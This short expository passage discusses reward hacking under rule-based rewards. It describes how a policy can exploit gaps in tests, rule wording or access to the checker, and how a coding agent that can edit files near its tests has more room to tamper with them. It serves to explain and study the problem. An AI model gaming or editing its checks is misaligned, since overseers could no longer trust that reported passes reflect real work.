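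With rule-based rewards for code and logic, a policy can still exploit gaps in the tests, the wording of the rule, or its access to the checker, instead of a neural reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. This is an improvement in one respect, because an engineer who finds a gap in a test suite can add the missing test, and that fix will keep working as the policy changes. Retraining a reward model doesn't guarantee a lasting fix.

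People have to look for gaps in a checker directly, because a rising reward isn't evidence of where they are. R1-Zero had little opportunity to interfere with its mathematics checker, since it could only write text that a separate program compared with a stored answer. A coding agent has far more opportunity if it can edit files and run commands in the same environment as its tests.
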